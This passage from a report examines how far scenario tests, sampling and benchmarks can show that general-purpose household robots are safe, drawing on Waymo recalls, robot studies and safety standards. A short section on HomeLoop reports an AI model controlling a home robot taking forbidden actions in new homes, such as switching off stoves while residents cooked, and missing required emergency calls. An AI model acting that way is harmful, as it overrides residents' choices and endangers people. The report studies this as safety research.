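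The examples are thought experiments and do not prove that such a list is impossible. No example could, because a tester can add any hazard that somebody can describe. The case for the premise depends on evidence of how often new hazards keep appearing.

### Roads are open too

Driving differs less from housework than Li and colleagues' contrast implies. *Bounding the open context* (2020), a University of York post by Simon Burton of Bosch, describes the road as an "open context", which engineers cannot fully specify when they design the vehicle because it is complex, unpredictable and changing. Burton does not expect them ever to understand it completely, even within an ODD. Some situations will be ones that nobody predicted, and others will involve familiar things that nobody realised could affect the vehicle.

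Rare events add to the problem because surprises can be common even when each kind of surprise is very rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that roads produce 10,000 kinds of dangerous surprise, and that each kind comes up once in 100 million miles on average. A fleet will then meet a surprise about every 10,000 miles. After 100 million miles of testing, it will have missed about 37% of the kinds, and it will still be meeting a new kind about every 27,000 miles.

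Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks in 2026 shows that familiar situations can be difficult too. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the roadworks or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was supposed to recognise roadworks better, give them higher priority and slow down when it detected that the car might be in them. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

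Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes two events from that period. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then withdrew them from freeways everywhere else. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working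 on a remedy when it announced another recall later that month.

By November, lane closures were a known hazard. Waymo had already traced the problem, changed its software and put the cars back on the freeway. Either the new software still failed at closures like those in the spring, or the autumn closures differed in ways that the changes didn't deal with. In both cases, "closed freeway lane" was too broad a type for success at some closures to show that the cars could handle the rest. The failures happened inside a declared ODD, and they support the premise about untested situations. Another fix may have had the same problem. US regulators are investigating whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the update.

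Driving can also depend on earlier events. A driver who loses sight of a police officer directing traffic has to remember the officer's last signal. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

### What still separates driving from housework

Driving is clearly unbounded in three of the five senses: it has a huge number of combinations, depends on earlier events and changes over time. The main difference is that every trip is the same task. When Waymo learns that its cars misread lane closures, every car in the fleet has the same job at every closure. The developer of a household robot that tips over a pitcher by pulling a lamp cord has to work out whether the lesson also applies to phone chargers, tablecloths, dog leads and curtains.

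Drivers also follow shared rules. Cones, signs and school-bus lights show drivers how to behave even in places they don't know, and the law gives testers much of their pass criterion. Testers didn't need to know local customs in Burlingame to judge that the three cars should not have entered the closed lanes. Homes have no equivalent rules. A family can pour bleach into an unmarked bottle, and a visitor can move it to another cupboard.

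Developers of self-driving cars can measure exposure in miles. Miles differ in difficulty, but a developer can sort them by type of road and compare injuries per mile with the rate for human drivers, as Waymo does. A general-purpose robot has no equally natural unit. Hours of operation count folding towels and deep-frying equally, so injuries per hour could rise because owners asked for more dangerous tasks, even if the robot performed each task as well as before.

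A car in difficulty can usually pull over and park, whatever the purpose of the trip, though this is harder where roadworks have removed the hard shoulder. A household robot has no equivalent fallback. Tsai and colleagues point out that an abrupt stop may spill a hot drink, dropping an object may hurt somebody, and freezing may make the robot unstable. If a robot detects the tight cord while it is holding the lamp, it still has to find somewhere to put the lamp down.

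Vehicle developers can also change the ODD in ways that are easy to state. The DMV approved a larger ODD for Northern California in November 2025, as Waymo's map shows, and removed freeways from it a year later. After an earlier recall over flooded roads, Waymo added weather restrictions as a temporary remedy, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. These changes resemble Burton's advice to start with a restricted set of scenarios and widen it as confidence grows. A short order ended the closed-lane incidents on California's freeways before anyone had fixed the software. It would be much harder to write an order that kept a home robot away from every cord that might be caught on something.

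These differences make coverage easier to achieve for vehicles and mistakes easier to contain, but the list of driving scenarios is still incomplete. Robots shouldn't be held to a standard of complete coverage that no driverless taxi has met.

### Sampling real use

One objection to the argument is that a developer can gather evidence about safety without listing scenarios. A pollster can use a random sample to estimate how many people plan to move house without having a list of their reasons. A developer could likewise take a random sample of the tasks that owners give their robots, watch the robot do each one, and count the injuries. Caught cords and mixed cleaning products would turn up in the sample about as often as they do in real life, whether or not anyone had thought of them.

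Sinha and colleagues come close to this position when they include statistically rigorous trials on real robots among the evidence for a safety case. They don't present it as an objection to the argument that scenarios cannot cover a general-purpose robot, because they don't make that argument.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't refute the premise about coverage, because a random sample has no coverage figure until somebody defines a set of situations to measure it against. It does show that other evidence can support a safety claim. An estimated injury rate can be informative even if the developer doesn't know what fraction of all possible situations the sample contained.

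Sampling still requires the developer to declare a population, because a sample represents only the homes, owners, period and software version it came from. Results from 200 childless couples in new flats are weak evidence about how the robot will behave in a house with a toddler. But describing a population is much easier than describing everything that can happen in it. A developer can specify "households in this country that buy the robot in its first year" without knowing what those homes contain.

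Real use also cannot be sampled before it begins, so the developer has to put robots into homes, perhaps with a person supervising each one, to learn whether they are safe enough to be there. Sinha and colleagues call real-world safety testing unsafe by definition, as well as slow and costly. A supervisor reduces the risk but also changes the test, since the supervisor may catch a falling pitcher. If serious injuries are rare, the sample must be very large before a record without any is good evidence of safety.

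To avoid the danger, a developer might sample real tasks and recreate them in a simulator. This would give the scenarios realistic frequencies, which Waymo's list deliberately lacks, but the simulator can recreate only what the record contains. If the record includes the instruction, the objects and their positions but not the route of the lamp's cord, the cord will never snag in the simulation.

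### Fewer harms than tasks

A different objection is that a list of the ways a robot can harm people fits on a page, however many tasks the robot can do. It can burn, cut, crush, shock, poison or choke somebody, knock them down, or start a fire. The developer could then use the same safety criterion for every task, that nobody suffers any harm on the list.

Tsai and colleagues provide most of the answer to this objection by separating the task from what the robot must protect while doing it. Whichever room the robot is carrying a hot drink to, and whether a chair or a dog is in its way, it must not spill the drink on a person or an animal. If the task involves a lamp and the robot leaves the lamp alone without tipping over the pitcher, the result is a safe non-completion, because the task failed but nothing protected was harmed.

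The claim that every task needs its own criterion is true of success, but a robot's tasks can share a criterion of safety. The question for a safety case is whether anyone gets hurt, and a developer can ask it about both folding laundry and frying eggs.

However, a short list of injuries does not produce a short list of scenarios. Testing for poisoning requires setting up a situation in which the robot might poison someone, and there are a great many such situations. The danger also depends on the person. Sinha and colleagues' examples include serving peanuts to a person who is allergic to them and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. Either food would be harmless to most adults. Declaring the conditions is therefore still difficult after the developer has settled the criterion.

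The criterion can also be hard to apply during a test. Sinha and colleagues note that semantic hazards often take longer to cause harm than collisions do. A blanket on a space heater may catch fire long after the robot has finished tidying and passed the test. Another difficulty is that simulators register only the kinds of damage that somebody has programmed. Tsai and colleagues mention OopsieVerse, which models mechanical, thermal and fluid damage. A simulator limited to those three would register no damage if the robot mixed bleach and ammonia without spilling any.

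A little experimental evidence suggests that recognising how a harm could come about is harder than preventing it once recognised. CORE infers rules from what a robot's camera sees, marks out the areas where those rules apply, and keeps the robot within safe boundaries. Tsai and colleagues report that, in 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or misplacing a boundary, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary. Thirty trials of one system cannot establish a general rule, but the result is what one would expect if listing harms were easier than recognising how they could come about.

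### What the conclusion rules out

A developer could combine the two objections by watching a random sample of real use and counting injuries of any kind. This would require neither a list of situations nor a criterion for each task. It would not be scenario testing, though, because a scenario is a situation described before the test. The argument therefore holds for scenario testing, but not for this kind of sampling.

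The argument implies that a score on described scenarios cannot by itself show that a general-purpose robot is safe enough for homes in general. This holds even for a perfect score, and for 100,000 scenarios as much as for 1,000 if they all come from the same people's ideas about what can go wrong. A developer who makes the claim needs a further reason to believe that the untested situations are enough like the tested ones, or that something will protect people when they are not.

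Scenario tests still have plenty of uses. One failed test can show that a robot is dangerous in a particular situation, even if the tester doesn't know how many other situations exist. Tests can show whether a new version of the software still makes the old mistakes. They can also support a claim about a limited job, such as folding towels in a hotel laundry, where a developer can describe the conditions in reasonable detail. And they can be part of a safety case that also relies on safeguards and records of real use.

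The conclusion also does not imply that general-purpose robots are dangerous. A robot might be safer than the people who now do the same housework, even if no set of scenarios could show it. A good score should raise confidence only to the extent that a robot's performance in the homes where it was tested predicts its performance elsewhere, which developers can measure.

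## What tests in some homes show about other homes

A robot that can clear the table in ten kitchens will probably manage in an eleventh if small differences between kitchens affect it only slightly. If a lower worktop or an odd-shaped mug can make it fail completely, success in ten kitchens is much weaker evidence. Some researchers study this by testing robots in places that supplied none of the training data, where many things differ at once. Others change one thing at a time, usually in a simulator, and measure how much worse the robot does.

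### Robots in new homes

*On Bringing Robots Home* (Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues, 2023), an early home experiment, mostly tested how fast a robot could learn. The team took a one-armed wheeled robot to 10 homes in and around New York City and tried 109 household tasks. Their system, Dobb·E, succeeded in 81% of attempts. For each task, however, somebody first spent five minutes demonstrating it in that home with a hand-held gripper, and the team then spent fifteen minutes adapting the robot's model. The result is therefore weak evidence about a robot that has to start work without first being taught the task in that home.

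*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports tests in environments not used for training. The researchers recorded demonstrations of two jobs, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat, in 32 environments. They trained single-job models on between 1 and 32 of these environments and ran each model five times in each of eight new ones. Performance followed a rough power law, meaning that each doubling of the number of training environments had a similar proportional effect. Extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. The researchers then collected varied demonstrations of two more jobs, folding towels and unplugging chargers, and the resulting single-job models succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new environments.

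Physical Intelligence ran a similar experiment with a household robot that can do several jobs. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model of the same name, trained partly on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes. To isolate the effect of variety, the researchers trained versions on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same number of examples for each. They tested each version in new mock kitchens and bedrooms on four chores: putting dishes in the sink, packing items into a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. Versions trained on more locations generally performed better. The 104-location version did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms themselves.

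For those four chores, enough variety in training almost removed the disadvantage of working somewhere new. This is good evidence against taking the premise about untested situations literally. But the robot improved more slowly at handling types of object missing from its training, and the final test covered only three real homes, with 10 trials of each task.

New tasks seem to be harder for robots than new rooms. *π0.7* (2026) describes a successor to π0.5 and reports tests in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms. The new model followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than π0.5 did. Across all the experiments, success often exceeded 90% on tasks from the training data, but was between 60% and 80% on new tasks and on tasks that only a different type of robot had demonstrated. The researchers found it hard to say which tasks were truly new, because the training data is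 so large that it may contain related skills. This is a problem for a safety case, because a developer who doesn't know how new a tested task was can't tell how well the result predicts performance on other new tasks.

The results of the largest recent test were much less encouraging. In September and October 2026, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) compared eight AI systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories. Five were robot models, including π0.5, and three were general AI models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In each comparison, an operator made up a task using whatever objects were available, and two systems attempted it in turn on the same robot, without the operator knowing which was which. Across 5,699 of these comparisons, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six task categories. The overall success rate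 was 30.7% on the easiest tasks and 0.4% on the hardest.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained the five robot models on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 set tasks, recorded at the test site. After this training, π0.5 succeeded in 84% of trials on one type of robot arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. It ranked first of the five models on both machines, but without the extra training it had ranked fifth on the single arm and fourth on the two-armed robot. The two parts of the study used different tasks and different versions of the models, so training on site may not explain the whole reversal. A developer who showed a robot working only where it had been trained could badly mislead people about how it would perform elsewhere.

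These results are compatible with Physical Intelligence's. Its researchers changed the home but used only chores and robots that the training data covered well, while the RoboColosseum operators changed the place, the objects and the task together. Success at making beds in new bedrooms is therefore good evidence that a robot can make beds in other bedrooms, but poor evidence that it can do whatever else an owner might ask for.

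### Which changes hurt most

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many robot models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered these tasks in seven ways, including moving the camera, starting the robot's arm in a different pose and rewording the instruction. The success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 97.1% of the time on the original tasks and also did worst on these two changes.

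Newer models perform better on average. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% across all the altered tasks, 2.1 percentage points higher than π0.5's. The table gives success rates for six of the seven kinds of change.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pose of the arm | 6.6% | 37.2% | 96.2% |
| Camera view | 15.8% | 59.7% | 60.9% |
| Arrangement of objects | 70.4% | 77.1% | 58.4% |
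| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 94.1% |

ΔWAM performs well from a new starting pose but does worse than the older models when the objects are rearranged. The model in *RoboSeed* (2026) shows a different pattern. It scores 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% on 10,030 altered versions, but its scores are far lower when the starting pose (60.77%) or camera view (65.67%) changes than when the lighting or background does. An average can also hide a severe weakness. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) came fourth of fourteen on the altered tasks overall, but succeeded only 9.8% of the time when the camera moved.

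For most of these models, the exact angle from which the robot views the worktop matters far more than the colour of the walls, though a person comparing two kitchens would probably notice the colour first. A developer therefore can't judge by eye whether an untested kitchen is similar enough to the tested ones, and a list of one model's weaknesses may not apply to the next.

The camera results overstate the problem for household robots in one respect, because these robots carry their cameras with them. But a robot will stop at a slightly different distance and angle each time it approaches a worktop, which changes both its view and its reach. Objects are also arranged differently from home to home, and from day to day within one home.

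A good score after a change can also be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT seemed to handle reworded instructions well, so Fei and colleagues tested it with no instruction, and on one group of tasks its performance barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of the usual alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero and the models tended to reach for the usual object. Rewording had done little harm because the model made little use of the instructions.

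*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 changes on three models trained on more varied data, with about 4,000 simulated runs per model. Replacing the object with an unfamiliar one had the largest effect, followed by moving the object, adding clutter, and giving instructions that required general knowledge. Blur and lighting had the smallest effects. Performance dropped less than in LIBERO-Plus. For π0 and a variant of it, moving the object cut average task progress by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check the simulator, Sedlacek and colleagues ran nearly 800 matched pairs of real and simulated trials. The results agreed closely, but the check covered only five of the changes and none of the purely verbal ones.

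Not every system is fragile in this way. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, access to the robot's ordinary control software. They tested it on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that changes the positions of objects and the tasks themselves. With no training on robot demonstrations, Claude Code succeeded 87.0% of the time. On a slightly smaller set of the same tests, OpenVLA (an earlier model than OpenVLA-OFT) and π0 score 0%, and π0.5 scores 12.8%. Claude Code usually wrote programs that measured where objects were, so it did not depend on having practised with them in particular places.

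On a harder set of kitchen tasks, the same approach succeeded only 26.3% of the time on tasks for which the benchmark supplies training data and 28.1% on tasks for which it doesn't. Both rates are low, but they are close enough that tests on some of those tasks would have given a fair idea of the success rate on the others. A developer needs that consistency to extrapolate, so it is harder to make a case for a robot with a higher average success rate whose performance drops unpredictably.

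Decisions can also fail to carry over from one home to another, even when movement is not a problem. In *HomeLoop*, ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built simulated homes in which an AI model directs a robot and devices such as smoke alarms and water valves. The simulator handles the robot's detailed movements. They tested Gemma 4 31B, an openly available model, on 20 tasks in one main house, then on 174 combinations of those tasks and ten further homes. A scripted program had shown that all 174 were possible. Gemma passed 73 of them (42.0%). It would have passed 105 (60.3%) if every task had turned out as it did in the main house.

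The errors also changed in kind. Gemma never took a forbidden action in the main experiment, but it did so 15 times in the further homes. In seven of the eight homes where it was tested with a resident cooking normally, it switched off the stove. More runs in the main house might not have revealed this. When ElMallah and colleagues repeated the 20 tasks there, only one result changed, whereas moving to other homes changed 48 of 174 results.

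### Why the number of homes limits the claim

Repeated trials in the same home are not independent, and neither are repeated tasks in one household's log. If the robot fails to open an awkward drawer on Monday, it will probably fail on Tuesday too. Statisticians call this clustered sampling, and 1,000 such trials can provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot's success rate averages 80% over all homes, and that the rate in individual homes varies around this average with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A tester chooses m homes at random and runs n trials in each. The standard error of the measured average, which is the typical size of its error, is

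√[σ²/m + (μ(1 − μ) − σ²)/(mn)]

where μ is 0.80 and σ is 0.15. The term σ²/m comes from the luck of which homes the tester chose, and more trials in the same homes do nothing to reduce it. The rest comes from chance within each home.

| Test | Standard error | Approximate 95% margin | Worth this many independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 homes, 100 trials each | 4.9 points | ±11 points | 67 |
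| 100 homes, 10 trials each | 1.9 points | ±4 points | 441 |
| 1,000 homes, 1 trial each | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points | 1,000 |

All three tests involve 1,000 trials. A tester who used 10 homes but treated the trials as independent would report a margin of error of 2.5 points when the correct margin is about 11. Running a million trials in the same 10 homes would reduce the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.7 points.

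The number of homes matters even more for a problem that affects only a few of them. Suppose 5% of homes have a long tablecloth that the robot always drags off the table along with everything on it. A random sample of 10 homes has a 60% chance of including no such home, however many times the robot clears each table. With 100 homes, the chance falls to 0.6%.

Most published tests of robots cover few places. π0.5's final test used three homes, and the 90% success rates for folding towels and unplugging chargers come from eight environments. In *Demonstrating Mobile Manipulation in the Wild*, Bajracharya, Borders and colleagues (2024) tested a shopping robot during six separate weeks over 18 months, always in the same unmodified grocery store. Repeated testing in one store is an excellent way to find faults and improve a robot, but it provides a sample of only one for judging how the robot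 would perform in grocery stores in general.

Nguyen and colleagues had enough sites to check how much their results depended on the choice of site. They repeatedly split the sites into two halves, keeping all the results from each site in the same half, and ranked the AI systems separately in each. For two of the robots, the two rankings agreed on which of two systems was better about 85% of the time. For a low-cost arm called the SO-101, they agreed only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random rankings. Even the comparison of which system is better, which is simpler than measuring how often each succeeds, can therefore depend on where the tests take place.

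The calculation also assumes that the tested homes are a random sample of the homes where the robot will work, but volunteers' homes may be tidier than average, and the mix of homes may change after the robot goes on sale.

### Success rates and harm rates

The measurements so far have mostly covered success, but a robot can succeed at a task and still cause harm. ElMallah and colleagues cite an example from IS-Bench, a simulated test of household chores in which a robot's own actions can create hazards. The AI model GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely, so more than half of its successes were unsafe.

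Failures vary just as much, and success rates alone don't show the difference. In RoboColosseum, operators could stop a run that risked damaging the robot or the objects around it, and they scored it as a failure. One model, GR00T N1.7, had a 0% success rate on two of the tasks for the two-armed robot. In the cup-stacking task, it ran all 25 trials without completing the stack. In the microwave task, the operators ended testing after nine trials for safety reasons.

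Tsai and colleagues point out that a robot that gives up on a task may still be holding a full container, so giving up is not always a safe non-completion. A tester who stops recording when the task fails could miss a later spill.

HomeLoop also shows why "unsafe" needs a careful definition. A robot fails the cooking task if it switches off the stove, though the main harm is a spoiled meal. It fails the fire task if it doesn't call the emergency services, and someone could die as a result. In its runs in the main house, Gemma took no forbidden actions but made only one of the 20 emergency calls that the tasks required. A safety case would have to count the missing calls as well as any forbidden actions.

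Harm rates must be measured separately from success rates, and they are much harder to measure. A thousand trials are enough to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 90% one. But if a robot seriously injures someone once in 100,000 tasks, there is about a 99% chance that no injury will occur in those thousand trials. Rates this low are usually measured over a long period of operation, which needs its own statistical analysis. Trials in new homes can still reveal hazards that are common, even if only in some homes, and a developer should record these separately from failed tasks.

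### How far a developer can extrapolate

If developers train a robot to do a chore in many varied homes and then test it in a large random sample of new ones, its average success at that chore should be similar in other homes of the same sort. The experiments with π0.5 support this fairly well. The margin of error depends on the number of homes in the test.

The average success rate does not predict how well the robot will do in a particular home. In the invented example, a home where the robot fails half the time is only two standard deviations below the average, so a company with thousands of customers would have many such homes. On untested chores, the developer should expect a lower success rate but has little basis for estimating how much lower. A high success rate on any chore, in any number of homes, leaves the rate of rare injuries almost unknown.

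The weaker version of the premise about untested situations therefore still holds, but developers can meet its requirement by experiment for familiar chores in new homes. This work is much more manageable for a robot that does five chores than for one that accepts any request.

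## Restricting where the robot works and what it may be asked to do

A developer can reduce the coverage problem by giving the robot a bounded domain, which could limit where it works, which tasks it accepts, which things it handles and who may be nearby. Most humanoids already have narrow jobs, partly because they cannot yet do much else. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which summarises its annual market report, puts sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000 in 2025. Most current uses are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely.

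### What a developer can limit

Where a robot works is the easiest thing to limit. A locked door or a fence will contain it, as will a flight of stairs if it has wheels. Without a barrier, the robot can compare its position with a map and stop at a line drawn by the installer. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) suggest requiring mobile robots to carry receivers for radio signals that warn them away from marked areas. The robot can then detect a limit without understanding what it sees. It may still cross the line if its position estimate drifts, or if somebody carries it upstairs while it is switched off. A boundary also doesn't control what people bring inside it.

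A developer can limit a robot's tasks by offering a fixed menu, such as an app whose only buttons are "wash", "dry" and "fold". A robot that accepts ordinary speech needs a filter instead, a program that decides whether each request is on the permitted list. But the danger often comes from the steps the robot takes to carry out a permitted request. "Tidy the kitchen" might be allowed even though moving a pan of hot oil is not, so a second program would have to check each action and recognise that the pan contains hot oil.

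Leaving out hardware is a cruder but more dependable method. Vermeer and colleagues borrow the principle of least functionality from cybersecurity, which is to give a system only the features it needs for its job. A robot that never has to pick anything up should have no arms. This helps less with a robot that does laundry, because an arm that can lift a wet duvet can also lift a kettle.

Warehouses can limit which objects a robot handles by labelling them. The robot scans the barcode on a tote before lifting it, leaves anything without a valid code where it is, and uses sensors in its joints to check the weight. Clothes and toys have no such labels, so a home robot has to recognise them with its cameras. It may correctly identify a pair of jeans but be unable to detect a lighter in the pocket.

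A limit on who is present is easy to enforce only where somebody controls who enters. A warehouse can admit only trained staff with badges, and a laser scanner can stop the robot when anyone steps over a line. A household rule such as "no children under five in the room" requires the robot to judge ages from a camera image and notice a child behind the sofa. The owner could confirm in an app that the children are out, but the confirmation would be wrong as soon as they came home.

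Simple sensors can check position, weight, a barcode or an open gate, and engineers can test those sensors separately from the neural network that controls the robot. Checking for toddlers or dangerous chemicals requires a model that can recognize them, and a model that overlooks a hazard while doing a task may well overlook it while enforcing a limit. ISO's rule that the limits of a vehicle's ODD must be measurable makes sense for rain and speed, but many of the most important limits for a home robot would not meet it. A robot that does notice it has left its domain still needs a safe fallback.

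### A warehouse zone and a home

One hypothetical declaration restricts a humanoid to moving closed plastic totes from a conveyor to a rack in one zone of a warehouse. A second restricts a home robot to doing the laundry and tidying up on one floor of a house.

| Attribute | Warehouse zone | Home, laundry and tidying only | Still open in the home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Fenced area, 20 by 30 metres | One floor, excluding the bathroom | No |
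| Floor | Level concrete, inspected daily | Carpet, tiles, rugs, spills, toys | Mostly |
| Light | Fixed lamps | Anything from sunshine to darkness | Yes, but the robot can measure it |
| Task | Tote from conveyor to rack | Wash, dry and fold; put stray things away | Laundry no, tidying yes |
| Objects | One size of tote, up to 12 kg | Clothes, bedding and whatever is out of place | Yes |
| Hidden contents | Listed in the stock system | Pockets, boxes, unlabelled bottles | Yes |
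| Destination | Numbered rack position | Wherever the family keeps things | Yes |
| People and animals | Trained staff, who stop the robot before entering | Residents, children, visitors, pets | Yes |
| Earlier events | Logged by warehouse software | Mostly unrecorded | Yes |
| Changes | A manager approves them | Anybody makes them, at any time | Yes |

The warehouse declaration is close to an ODD for a vehicle. An engineer could describe the job with eight factors: the tote's weight, its position and angle on the conveyor, whether another tote is touching it, the shelf's height, how full the shelf is, the lighting and the robot's battery charge. With three values for each factor, there are 6,561 combinations. At ten minutes per test, one robot could test them all in about six and a half weeks.

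Those tests might still miss a fall, a hazard that a robot arm bolted to the floor doesn't have. According to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), current humanoids average 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight, and one that loses its balance could trap anyone underneath. In the warehouse zone, though, nobody should be close enough for that to happen while the robot is working.

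The home declaration settles the boundary but little else, mostly because "tidying" is so broad. Laundry involves fabrics and two machines, but an untidy room can contain almost anything, and the robot has to move whatever is out of place. Two of the accidents described earlier could easily happen during tidying: the lamp cord that pulls a pitcher off a table, and the blanket left on a space heater. A developer who restricted the robot to laundry and tidying would still have to test for both accidents.

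A tighter declaration would make the hazards easier to identify. The robot could handle only fabrics, take them only from a laundry basket, and put them only in the washing machine, the dryer or one named cupboard, while the owner adds the detergent. It would then not need to touch the lamp or a bottle of bleach, or put anything on the heater. Serious hazards would remain, including a cat asleep in the washing machine, a lighter in a pocket, and a cloth soaked in cooking oil that could catch fire in the dryer. A tester can write scenarios for all three and could probably find most of the others by asking people who do a lot of laundry, which nobody could do if the declaration covered "whatever is out of place".

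### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

A declaration describes the domain that the developer intends, but the robot's actual domain depends on its owner, who may be in a hurry and ask a laundry robot to take a pan off the hob. In machinery safety, this is called "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the manufacturer didn't intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. It differs from sabotage because the owner means no harm.

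Engineers who follow this approach begin by writing down the machine's intended use. They list the hazards that could arise in that use and in foreseeable misuse, and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. They then reduce the risks, preferably by changing the design. If a gripper could crush a finger, they might fit a weaker motor. If that isn't enough, they add protective devices, such as a sensor that opens the gripper, and use warnings and instructions to address any risk that remains. *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO 13482, 2014) sets requirements for safe design, protective measures and information for users.

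None of this requires the manufacturer to cover a given share of possible situations. ISO's companion document on testing personal care robots describes test methods but lets the manufacturer choose which tests to run, and with what settings, based on its own risk assessment. The manufacturer may also accept other tests. Machinery safety aims to cover the ways a machine can fail, so it depends on how complete the manufacturer's list of hazards is.

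In factories, such a list has a good chance of being complete because somebody examines the finished installation. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has two parts. The first, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an "incomplete machine" because its maker cannot know what tool it will hold or what will stand next to it. The second, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers the complete installation and requires the integrator, the firm that sets up the robot for a particular job, to foresee misuse. Companies that use robots have duties too, and Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) describes a US standard on what they must do to operate mobile robots safely from day to day.

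A household has no integrator, so no engineer assesses the home before the owner starts using the robot. The manufacturer instead has to foresee what all its customers' homes will contain, which brings back much of the difficulty of declaring the operating conditions.

Narrowing a robot's intended use on paper does little for a safety case until somebody enforces the limits. If a manufacturer writes "any household task", every hazard of housework arises in intended use. If it writes "laundry and tidying", fewer hazards arise in intended use, but people can be expected to ask the robot to move a hot pan, so that hazard still arises through foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer can treat the hazard as dealt with only if the robot reliably refuses the request or cannot carry it out.

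### Robot standards and rules at the end of 2026

The new edition of ISO 10218 came out in February 2025. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), it absorbed a separate specification for robots that work close to people and added new classes of robot, each with its own safety requirements and test methods. Both parts of the standard exclude household products, places the public can enter, and hazards that arise because the robot can move around. The standard could therefore apply to the arms of the warehouse humanoid, but not to the risk that it falls over while walking.

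A standard for that risk is still being developed. According to ISO's proposal for it, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that must actively keep their balance, and the existing standard for personal care robots excludes industrial sites. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, would cover balancing robots at industrial sites. It was a committee draft in the middle of 2026, and a second part on installation is planned. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

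The scope of the ISO draft combines several limits a developer might set on where a robot works, who is near it and what it handles. The robot must work in an industrial environment, defined as a workplace where the public is "excluded or restricted from access". The draft doesn't cover underground sites, explosive atmospheres or the handling of dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. The tote-moving humanoid fits comfortably within these limits.

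Home robots come under ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers fairly open-ended jobs. BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots* lists opening curtains, fetching drinks, switching equipment on and picking things up from the floor. The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends to commercial service robots and includes requirements for physical contact with people. By mid-2026 ISO had the final text and was waiting for formal approval.

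European law will apply before the standards meant to support it are published. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing an older directive. A September 2026 guide for manufacturers and buyers reported that none of five planned ISO documents for humanoids and legged robots, including ISO 25785-1 and the revision of ISO 13482, had been published. If a manufacturer follows a standard the EU has officially recognised, its product is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Without such a standard, the manufacturer has to show compliance in some other way.

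Le Fil Robotique also notes that a robot's compliance depends on how it is used, so the same humanoid may fall under one set of standards on a production line and another as a service robot. It advises buyers to settle where the robot will work, what it will do, whom it will meet and under what conditions before they talk to a manufacturer, which in effect asks each buyer to define an operational design domain.

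Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that China's market regulator has approved six humanoid standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, from perception to task operation, and the sixth covers simulation platforms for testing. At least some are voluntary, including those on perception. 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026) reports that those on motion control and task operation are also voluntary.

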